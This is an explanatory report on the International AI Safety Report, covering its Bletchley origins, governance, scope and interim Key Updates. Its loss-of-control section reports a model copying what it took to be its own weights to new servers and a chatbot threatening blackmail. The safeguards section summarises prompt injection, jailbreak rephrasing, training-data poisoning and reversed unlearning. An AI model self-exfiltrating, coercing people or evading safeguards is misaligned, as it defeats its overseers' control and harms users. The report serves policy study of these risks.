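# How one scientific assessment of AI can inform several governments

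## Why governments want a shared assessment of AI

In a scientific assessment, experts judge what existing research shows, and with how much certainty, for people who must make decisions. Governments have used international assessments of the ozone layer since the 1980s and of climate change since 1990. Artificial intelligence now has two main assessments. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued a preliminary report in July 2026. People in governments that disagree about AI policy read both. Some of those governments worry most about attacks on their security, some about unsafe products, and some about missing AI's economic benefits.

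### What an assessment adds to a study, a national report or a treaty

In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies compared eight environmental assessments and defined such assessments as "collective, deliberative processes by which experts review, analyze, and synthesize scientific knowledge" in response to what users need to know. An assessment starts from questions that matter to somebody's decision, whereas ordinary research can start from any question that interests a scientist. The committee added that the process may influence decisions as much as the report does, if the intended readers take part in it.

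A single study covers one experiment or one body of data, and the next study may contradict it. For example, climate scientists' evidence on temperature trends in the lower atmosphere had long been inconsistent. A US government assessment published in May 2006 appears to have resolved the discrepancy, according to the National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007), a brief of a committee's findings.

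AI research has few ways of settling such disputes for officials. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about a leading machine-learning conference, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming scientific consensus. The conference helps produce a great deal of evidence but plays no part in forming consensus for AI policy, and the paper identifies no established process elsewhere that does so. The paper predates the UN panel. The International AI Safety Report already existed, but its contributors differ on some points, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the second edition.

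A national report can synthesise research as well as a shared one, but a single government chooses its questions and experts, so officials elsewhere have reason to ask whose interests it serves. That suspicion is a particular problem for AI, which *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes as more entangled than climate change in geopolitical tension and national strategy.

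Governments can take part in a scientific assessment years before they agree on any rule, because taking part, unlike joining a treaty, does not bind them to act. Pouget and colleagues argue that progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation required shared scientific understanding, though this understanding did not guarantee cooperation.

Governments that dislike regulation want evidence too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the comments that US regulators receive from the public, cites directives from two administrations that held sharply different views of regulation but both made evidence the foundation of policy. The study also names the lack of a single body able to form expert consensus as one of the difficulties of regulating AI.

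### The Bletchley commission

The AI Safety Report goes back to a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed there on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It chiefly concerned "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to writing software.

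The governments agreed from the start to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in light of it. They recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

The commission followed on the second day, with Mexico now on the list of countries. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement by the summit's chair, set the terms. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, would chair the work. An Expert Advisory Panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise him, and the UK would supply the secretariat. The writers would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for further research, but make no recommendations on policy or regulation. They had to publish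 before the next summit.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had proposed the idea a week earlier. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as the inspiration and announced that every country had committed to nominating experts. The resemblance is loose, because governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, whereas the Bletchley terms gave their nominees an advisory role.

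### Different priorities, one finding

The summit showed how far the participants' interests diverged. A smaller group of governments agreed with AI companies on a plan to test models before and after release. The UK government described a role for states in this testing, "particularly for critical national security, safety and society harms". Its *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants. China, India and Kenya had joined the declaration but were not in the testing group. A security official reads an assessment to learn how much a model could help someone planning an attack.

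Product regulators need to apply the same assessment to the categories in their laws. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the results of widespread deployment across society, such as disruption of labour markets, and they explain the difference in a footnote. An official in Brussels deciding which models fall under the Act must therefore work out how the evidence fits the law's categories before using it.

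Ministries concerned with industry often start from AI's benefits. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, introduces the 2026 edition as a way to build trust and enable adoption, so that AI can deliver prosperity. Pouget and colleagues warn that an assessment confined to risks may frustrate countries that want to grow their own AI industries, such as China and France. Ireland's representative on the advisory panel objected to the 2024 interim version on similar grounds, calling its general tone "excessively negative".

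For poorer countries, the obstacle may be getting access to AI at all. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote another foreword to the 2026 edition, links AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. At Bletchley, the governments had also welcomed policies to help developing countries build their capacity in AI, including the skills to use and oversee it.

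All these readers could accept one finding from the 2026 edition. In a competition, an AI agent (a system that can act with limited human oversight) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker break in. The software's owner can use the same agent to find and repair the flaw, and Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

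A security ministry could respond by having government specialists test such agents before companies release them. A product regulator might instead require software makers to search their code with an agent before they sell it. A ministry that puts growth first could subsidise the defensive use of AI and resist rules that would slow it down. A government with few computer-security specialists might ask for affordable access to the agents and for training, so that its staff can repair the flaws the agents find.

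These are examples, and one government could combine several of them while accepting the 77% figure. The choice depends on which harms a government fears most, what it can afford and which mistake it would rather make. Given the evidence, no ministry could now reasonably plan on the assumption that AI cannot find flaws in real software. But one competition is limited evidence, and Bengio and colleagues warn that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

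### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An assessment needs more than accuracy to be used. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) identifies three qualities that make scientific information more likely to influence action: credibility, salience and legitimacy. An assessment is credible if readers believe its evidence and reasoning are sound, salient if it answers the questions they face while the answers can still be used, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of people like them. Because readers judge all three, the same text can be much more credible in one capital than in another.

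*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), an earlier working paper by the same group, explains the idea in more detail. It gives the example of farmers, who need to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. A forecast of the quantity alone may be credible and still not help them decide when to plant. The paper also argues that each of the three qualities has a threshold, so if readers find one badly lacking, strength in the other two will not make up for it.

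Governments made little use of the Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995, even though leading scientists took part and its scientific credibility was high. The National Research Council blames the lack of an authorising body, meaning a group of governments that had asked for the work and would receive it. Cash and colleagues argue that the assessment lacked salience because the countries in the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen. The two explanations fit together, since scientists whom no government has commissioned have to guess what governments want to know.

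Cash and colleagues found in 2003 that efforts to increase salience, credibility or legitimacy normally reduce the other two. Government review is a clear example. When more governments comment on a draft, more of them can check that it reflects their circumstances, which may increase its legitimacy. But each round of comments takes time, and the writers have to answer objections that may conflict. The assessment becomes less salient if it arrives after the decision. It can also lose credibility if scientists suspect that delegates have softened a conclusion to suit their governments.

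Delay is especially harmful with AI. The climate panel's full process typically takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues report that in a single year, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete went from those taking a person under ten minutes to those taking about half an hour. An assessment of AI that took as long as the climate panel's would describe systems that most users had stopped using long before.

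An assessment limited to peer-reviewed papers, which other specialists have checked before publication, would look more credible to many scientists. But it would miss much of the newest work, because AI researchers often publish important results outside peer review and companies keep much of their data private. Including company data brings the evidence up to date but leaves readers wondering what the companies chose to withhold.

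The trade-off is not inevitable, however. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers worked with scientists on models of a shrinking aquifer, the underground water on which the region's farms depend. The farmers and managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and local technicians supplied measurements from wells. Federal scientists built the models and had their peers review them. Cash and colleagues found that this arrangement, with local officials acting as go-betweens, achieved enough of all three qualities. But the process was long, beginning in the 1970s, and it involved people in one part of one state who could meet regularly. Serving more than thirty governments and international organisations with rival interests is much harder.

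### The evidence dilemma

Officials must often decide about AI before the evidence is firm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early risks adopting ineffective rules that may be hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that it could have prevented. The dilemma is worse for general-purpose AI than for most products because the systems change quickly and researchers need time to measure their effects on society.

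In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to say how much material barriers, such as the need for the right equipment, hold back would-be attackers. A government that imposed strict rules on this evidence might burden useful research for little gain in safety, but if it waited for proof, an attack might happen first.

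An assessment can show officials how strong the evidence is on each point and where the gaps lie, so that they know what uncertainties they are accepting when they decide. It can also spare a small ministry the work of sorting through thousands of papers. It cannot remove the dilemma, and the decision still depends on how much risk a society will tolerate, which is a political matter.

For that reason, assessments of this kind aim to be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, giving evidence on the choices governments face without recommending one. Bengio and colleagues report, for instance, that safeguards against harmful requests have become harder to defeat, but that users can still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. That finding bears directly on whether a government should rely on companies' safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues leave that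 decision to the government. Pouget and colleagues defend such neutrality as a way to protect scientific credibility and keep the work out of global politics.

An assessment that makes no policy recommendations can still favor some concerns over others, because somebody has to choose its topics. Pouget and colleagues concede that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI could implicitly rank those risks above other countries' concerns. Leaving out recommendations may also make an assessment less relevant to policymakers. The National Academies committee counted it a strength when an assessment gives any recommendations in practical terms to the people who can carry them out, at the time they need them. A minister drafting a bill may find a careful survey of the evidence less helpful than a proposal.

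Support from governments matters as much as the text. The National Research Council found that a well-defined mandate and consistent support from those who had requested the work contributed importantly to the Arctic climate assessment and the ozone assessments. The Bletchley commission covered a first report and did not promise a permanent institution, and nominating an expert does not commit a government to accepting the findings. Three questions therefore apply to every assessment that governments try to share: whom it serves, what keeps it credible and current, and what keeps governments behind it.

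## The International AI Safety Report: who writes it and who reviews it

Independent researchers write the International AI Safety Report. Governments can comment on drafts, but they cannot change the wording. The team has published three versions: an interim report in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second full report in February 2026. Between versions, the team changed the scope, the use of evidence and the list of reviewers. Some of these changes met critics' demands, and others went against them.

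### From planning to publication

While the 2026 edition was being planned, from February to July 2025, its Chair, Yoshua Bengio, took advice from Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the previous edition's lead writer and scientific lead. The lead writers of the 2026 edition were Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French research institute. The team also included three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Most of them work at universities or policy research organisations, and none lists a large AI developer as an employer. Thirteen of the 28 people in the 2025 writing group also wrote for the 2026 edition, but most of the 2026 writers had not written for the first full report.

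Bengio and colleagues describe two rounds of review. In the first, outside specialists read early drafts. For the second, the writers compiled a full draft and sent it to the Expert Advisory Panel, 24 senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Eighteen companies took part, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

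About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the draft. At least five of them, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, employ someone who helped write it. Their comments may still have been useful, but the review was a weaker check than the number of organisations suggests.

The edition published on 3 February 2026 draws on evidence published before December 2025. Even a two-month gap can matter. Work on the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models in programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a note to the *International AI Safety Report* asking readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the results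 out of reach. Since October 2025 the team has also issued Key Updates, short reports between the annual editions.

### Who decides when a reviewer objects

The UK government published the rules for the project in February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Under these rules, the Chair appoints the writers and decides the scope and the final wording. The panel meets at least twice while the writers work on a report. The secretariat, which handles the administration, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. If panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat seek a consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. The panel then receives a near-final version. A member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

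Suppose a nominee thinks a sentence about cyberattacks exaggerates the danger. The nominee can cite other studies, propose different wording and try to persuade the rest of the panel. If the writers reject the change and the Chair agrees with them, the nominee can record a dissent but cannot remove the sentence. The nominee's government also cannot delay publication by withholding approval, because the procedure does not require government approval.

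The UK government wrote these rules for the interim and first full reports and called for a review before any later one. The 2026 edition divides power in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only", that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. These statements don't show how often, if ever, Bengio overrules his writers, but no government shares in the decision.

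Governments have more influence before the writing starts. They choose their nominees to the panel, and in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the panel for helping to shape the scope of the interim report before commenting on the full draft. The British government has had the most influence. According to Pouget and colleagues, it set the procedures alone. Staff of its AI Security Institute run the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, and under the 2024 rules the secretariat advises the Chair on whom to appoint as writers. Bengio writes that the UK government agreed to the scientists' complete independence. The rules support this claim because they leave the wording to the Chair.

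This arrangement protects credibility but somewhat reduces legitimacy, because a government that could not change the text has less reason to defend it when a finding becomes inconvenient.

### Twenty-nine countries and three organisations

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 32 nominees, from 29 countries, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations. The 2025 edition had nominees from 30 countries, and the one missing in 2026 is the United States. The launch announcement for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), counts countries and organisations together when it mentions nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations".

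The countries on the panel are those that Britain invited to the Bletchley summit, so most governments have never had a nominee. The nominees have very different jobs. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025, China's and Brazil's nominees are professors, the European Union's nominee works in its AI Office, Kenya's works in a ministry, and Japan's is the chief technology officer of Sony. According to the same list, nominees are responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries.

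Bengio and colleagues count the panel among the "over 100 independent experts" behind the 2026 edition. The word "independent" suits the writers better than the panel, because a civil servant who reports to a minister can give sound technical advice but is not independent in the way a university researcher is.

### How the three versions differ

The team had about six months for the interim report. Bengio excluded company representatives from that version to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies and civil society to submit evidence for the next one. The first full report was much longer and added a section on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The second full report is shorter. Transformer's launch-day interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), gives its length as 220 pages, including references. The page on which the conclusion begins is a fairer basis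 for comparing the reports' lengths, because it leaves out the references.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 | Over 100 |
| Nominees | 30 countries, EU, UN | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI | Risks of general-purpose AI | "Emerging risks" of general-purpose AI |
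| Companies reviewing the draft | None | 14 | 18 |
| Page on which the conclusion begins | 83 | 214 | 146 |

After the interim report, Bengio said he wanted to cover in more depth the environmental impact of AI and the "AI divide" that keeps people in some countries from sharing its benefits. Both topics had their own sections in the January 2025 edition but not in the 2026 edition.

### The narrowing to emerging risks

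Bengio and colleagues define emerging risks as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They give two main reasons for focusing on them. First, scientists understand these risks least, so governments face the evidence dilemma most acutely and gain most from a careful review. Second, a narrower report would complement the UN panel, which was to consider broader effects on society. Bengio writes that the decision followed "extensive consultation", but he does not say who took part.

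According to a footnote, the new edition leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. The contents pages show that the sections on the global divide in AI research and on market concentration, meaning the control of AI by a few companies, are also gone. The only new risk section, on human autonomy, covers people who rely on AI so heavily that their critical thinking suffers, and users of "companion" apps who become lonelier.

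This division of topics makes more sense as a way of sharing work between two bodies than as a scientific distinction. Criminals already use AI for scams and fake sexual images, and Bengio and colleagues call those harms well documented, yet the report still covers them. Biased decisions and leaks of personal data are also familiar harms that newer AI systems can make worse, but the report leaves them out.

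Security officials gain most from the change, because the report is now shorter and a larger share of it covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Labour ministries still have their section, but a data protection authority, environment ministry or copyright office has to rely on the 2025 edition, whose evidence stops in December 2024, or turn to the UN panel, which published its preliminary report five months after the 2026 edition. Poorer countries lose the section on the AI research divide, although the 2026 edition still reports how unevenly people around the world use AI.

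There is a good argument for accepting these losses. Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that a wider scope would slow the work down and give countries more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might also object that it diluted the discussion of risks. Pouget and colleagues recommended two assessments: a broad one from the UN, with governments closely involved, and a faster annual one by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. The 2026 edition fits that plan. But the plan serves data protection and environment officials only if the UN panel examines their topics in similar depth.

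Bengio seems uneasy about one of the gaps. He told Transformer that people pay too little attention to how AI could help companies build monopolies or politicians hold on to power. The 2025 edition had a separate section on the monopoly problem.

### Weak evidence and company data

The 2024 rules let the writers use high-quality sources that haven't been peer-reviewed, and require them to acknowledge the limits of the evidence and be open about contributors' interests. The interim report introduced an asterisk in the reference list to mark anything published by an AI company, and any preprint (a paper released before peer review) with at least half its authors from AI companies. The 2026 edition also uses the asterisk.

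In some parts of the International AI Safety Report, almost every source has an asterisk, which marks evidence supplied by AI companies. One chart in the 2026 edition compares AI systems with human experts on tests relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and shows the best systems close to the experts or ahead of them. All of its sources are documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official can see from the asterisks where the evidence came from, but still cannot check the results. Bengio and colleagues add that developers report such tests in varying detail and withhold some results because they are sensitive.

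The writers deal with this by describing how far each kind of evidence goes. On biological weapons, they report that controlled studies and new tests suggest that AI gives substantially more help than the internet alone. They add that larger studies must confirm this, and that the tests might overestimate or underestimate the real danger. It is also unclear whether AI mainly makes trained people more efficient or lets beginners do what they otherwise could not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped to pay for a study of beginners but had not yet reported the results. Most topics have a section on such "evidence gaps", which a research ministry can use as a list of studies to fund.

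### Scenarios and forecasts

For the 2026 edition, the team worked with the OECD on four scenarios, because no study can measure what AI will do in 2030. In the first, progress stalls, and AI systems quickly do some tasks that take people hours but remain unreliable. In the second, progress slows, and the systems become useful assistants. In the third, progress continues at its recent pace, and they can complete many professional tasks that might take a person a month. In the fourth, progress accelerates, and they match or surpass people in cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on their own.

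Each scenario has a precedent. The precedent for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. The precedent for acceleration is DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, so a finance minister cannot use them to predict how many jobs there will be in 2030. They are more useful for testing policies. A retraining scheme, for example, is risky if it would work only if progress slows.

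The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, supplied several of the report's forecasts, including one that deployment of self-driving vehicles will still be limited in 2030. Bengio and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, within a few years, two years of AI research would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median probability of 20%. Superforecasters, who are skilled at predicting events in many fields, gave 8%, or 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

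These figures are opinions, and both groups could be wrong. They are still more useful than a phrase such as "experts disagree" because readers can see how large the disagreement is and what would reduce it. Much of the gap came from disagreement about whether AI will soon be able to do long research projects.

### A contested finding: loss of control

Experts disagree widely about whether people could lose control of AI systems, and Bengio and colleagues had no way to settle the matter. The International AI Safety Report begins with a definition that both sides can accept. In a loss of control scenario, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible. Others think them likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the harm could be, and some take seriously the possibility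 of human extinction.

The rest of the discussion splits the problem into smaller questions that researchers can investigate, such as whether AI systems have the abilities needed for a loss of control. In a laboratory study, a model copied files presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers when it had the chance. In most such experiments, however, the systems fail in basic ways or the researchers notice what the systems are doing. The writers concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities for a real loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

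A system with the right abilities would also need a tendency to use them against people's wishes. An early version of one leading chatbot threatened to blackmail a user, although nobody had intended it to. The International AI Safety Report says it is unclear whether such incidents point to anything more dangerous. It also considers where a system operates, because one that can rent computing power and run its own programs has opportunities that a customer service chatbot does not.

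A sceptic and a worried expert could both accept all of this, though the sceptic would stress the basic failures and the worried expert the improvement. A government could act without choosing between them, for instance by limiting what AI systems may do inside a power grid. Bengio and colleagues point out that such limits might deprive the public of some of AI's benefits, and that giving AI systems broad permission might increase the danger if safeguards fail.

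The weakness of this approach is that an official cannot tell from the words "some" and "others" whether the sceptics are a small minority or most of the field. The interim report was more informative about the causes of the disagreement. Bengio traced differing views on several risks, including loss of control, to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the risks and how well those measures will work.

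### The Irish dissent

The interim report has a page for differing views, and both entries on it come from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee. In the first, he objected to the report's negative tone. He accepted that the text describes the future of AI as undecided, but thought the language could still make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report.

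In his second entry, he asked for the report to add an assessment of AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and a discussion of regulation alongside technical solutions. He also wanted it to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before developers build and release a system, and called their absence a "significant omission".

Bengio's team met some of these requests. Near the beginning of the first full report, they state that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, in most applications, though they leave a full account of its benefits to others. The 2026 edition has a section on how societies can absorb and recover from harm that AI causes. Its last chapter is called "Risk management", while the equivalent chapter in 2025 was called "Technical approaches to risk management". But the 2026 edition leaves human rights to broader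 assessments, such as the UN panel's.

Neither full report lists a page of differing views in its contents. The nominees may have been satisfied, or some may have preferred to raise their objections in a meeting because a dissent appears under the nominee's own name.

### Too technical, too Western, too close to companies

Other critics thought the report should have expressed more concern. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) responded to the first full report a week after it came out. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and organisations cause accidents together. He agreed with many of the report's findings, including that technical safeguards have serious limitations. But he considers "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction in terms, and he thought the finding about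 safeguards should alarm policymakers and lead them to a different idea of safety.

Dobbe's main argument is that nobody can make an AI model safe in isolation, because safety depends on everything around it. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. How many patients are harmed also depends on whether a doctor checks the answers, how much time the hospital allows for checking, and who is responsible for mistakes. A more accurate model would give fewer wrong answers but would not create those safeguards. Dobbe also complained that the report did not explain how its writers had chosen their list of risks or whether the list was complete.

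The 2026 edition lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer. It contains more on institutions than the previous edition and explains why it focuses on emerging risks. It does not describe how the team chose which emerging risks to cover, so this part of his criticism still holds.

The complaint that the report is too Western has some basis. Pouget and colleagues observed that most of the countries involved in the interim report were high-income. At a Brookings (2025) webinar shortly after the first full report, Chinasa Okolo, who had helped write both that report and the interim one, said that discussions of AI safety often put Western perspectives and technical risks first. She was talking about the field in general. In Brookings' *Examining advanced AI capabilities and risks*, she describes her contribution to the interim report, an analysis of how AI systems neglect non-Western languages and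 cultures.

The panel does include nominees from Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and the reviewers of the 2026 edition include the African Centre for Technology Studies and AI Safety Asia. But the writers decide what goes into the text, and most of them work in North America or Europe. Okolo is not in the 2026 writing group. The report no longer has a section on bias, though the 2026 edition still mentions that AI systems perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data.

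Pouget and colleagues faulted the interim report for having no means of using companies' unpublished data, but also warned that commercial interests could influence what companies share. Bengio's solution was to let companies comment on drafts without giving them control over the result. They review on the same terms as other reviewers, and the writers take up their suggestions "where appropriate". The team does not publish the comments, so outsiders cannot see which suggestions came from a company or what the writers did with them.

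The companies reviewing the report changed between the 2025 and 2026 editions. OpenAI joined, and Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers, is no longer listed. Chinese scientists still take part, as their government's nominee and as senior advisers. But five of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues give as examples of general-purpose AI come from Chinese developers, and none of those developers reviewed the draft.

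## Key Updates: revising the report between annual editions

Bengio had to add a note about OpenAI's o3 to the first full report because the text was out of date before it was published. Later in 2025, his team tried to update the report more regularly through Key Updates, each on one part of the field. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published in October, covered the capabilities of general-purpose AI and what they mean for risk. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* followed six weeks later and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

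### Why one report a year was too slow

Bengio writes in the October foreword that AI changes too fast for one report a year to keep up. Important developments can come within months, and sometimes weeks. His team's main example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. When the first full report came out, reasoning models were new and their importance was uncertain. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article published in Transformer on the same day as the update, that by October companies were training all major general-purpose models to reason this way.

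Developers had previously improved AI largely by building bigger models and training them on more data. In 2025, many of the biggest gains came from rewarding models for correct answers in a later stage of training, and from giving them more computing power while they work on a question. A regulator who judged a model's power only by the size of its initial training would have missed much of this improvement.

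Bengio and colleagues also worry that people get used to new abilities too fast. Abilities that would have startled users a year earlier soon seem like routine product changes, which makes it hard to judge how quickly AI is improving. A dated series of reports gives officials fixed points to compare.

However, the team released both updates late in the year, on 15 October and 25 November, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). Readers of the first full report therefore waited about nine months for any revision, then received two updates and a new edition within sixteen weeks. Bengio's statement in *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, suggests that one reason was to give decision-makers timely evidence before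 the second edition and the AI summit in India.

The department revised both web pages on 1 June 2026. They still list only two updates, both to the 2025 edition, so the February 2026 edition seems to have had none by then.

### The October update: better scores, with caveats

The October update runs to 32 pages, about ten of them references. Clare and Prunkl led a writing group of 16 people. Much of what they added to the January report concerns AI results on difficult tests. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from over 100 fields, the best models answered about 26% correctly in August 2025, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. The best systems solved over 60% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of tasks from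 real software projects, up from about 40% in late 2024.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt such scores. One study found that up to 35% of the text matched word for word on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on similar tests, which suggests that models had memorised questions during training. In another study, performance fell by as much as 65% when researchers reworded the questions. Results were also much lower on more realistic tests. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer service simulation and 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm.

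Two sets of experiments with programmers had opposite results. In large trials at several companies, developers who had an AI tool completed 26% more tasks. In the other, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. They were working on large programs they knew well, and may have been able to write the code themselves faster than they could coordinate with an assistant. A labour ministry could quote either result, but together they suggest that AI's effect on productivity depends heavily on the worker and the task.

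On biological weapons, the update reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released models with extra safeguards. It also cited a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, in which models outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. Bengio and colleagues add that many studies in this area lack peer review or independent replication, and that researchers still disagree about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker.

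### The November update: safeguards and their weaknesses

The November update is slightly shorter, at 28 pages, and had a writing group of 11. Its central idea is "defence in depth", which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that checks its answers, and watch for misuse after release. If each safeguard missed one attack in ten, and their failures were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three.

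That calculation is too optimistic because real attackers can look for a weakness in each layer in turn. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which attacks of this kind defeated several layers of safeguards. They also report developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. The success rate was falling, but attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only about 7% per attempt would produce that result.

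Some defences also take little data to defeat. Researchers found that 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to make it misbehave in response to a particular prompt. Developers of open-weight models have tried to make them "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers reversed this with fewer than 100 training examples. Removing the dangerous material before training appears to work better, although it is hard to find all of it in a very large dataset.

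The update also covers the rules that companies and governments have written. At least 12 companies had published or announced a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets out how a company will test and control its most capable models. That number had more than doubled in 2025. Many of the measures are voluntary, and one study found that companies had not consistently kept earlier voluntary commitments. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which marks AI-generated content, and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

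Governments and international organisations had introduced frameworks, including the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether these would work. In February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block their attacks.

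### How one figure aged

The October update reported that the longest programming tasks AI could complete took a person over two hours, while the February edition gave a figure of about half an hour. An official who read one and then the other might have concluded that AI had become worse at programming. The team published four versions of this finding in less than four months.

| Publication | Standard of success | Length of task, in human working time |
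|---|---|---|
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 50% of attempts | From 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year |
| Transformer article, October 2025 | 50% of attempts | From about 40 minutes in January to over 2 hours in August |
| Second full report, February 2026 | "Reliably" | From under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year |
| Press release for the second full report, February 2026 | Not stated | "Multiple hours" for some tasks |

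The main difference is how often the AI has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time skilled people need to complete it. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. The 80% horizon is shorter because the system must succeed four times in five. In December 2025, METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes, close to the half hour in the February edition.

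By May 2026, METR's 80% horizon for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was 3 hours 6 minutes, almost seven times the 27 minutes of five months earlier. Bengio and colleagues had cited an estimate that the difficulty of the software tasks AI agents can do doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have reached about 44 minutes.

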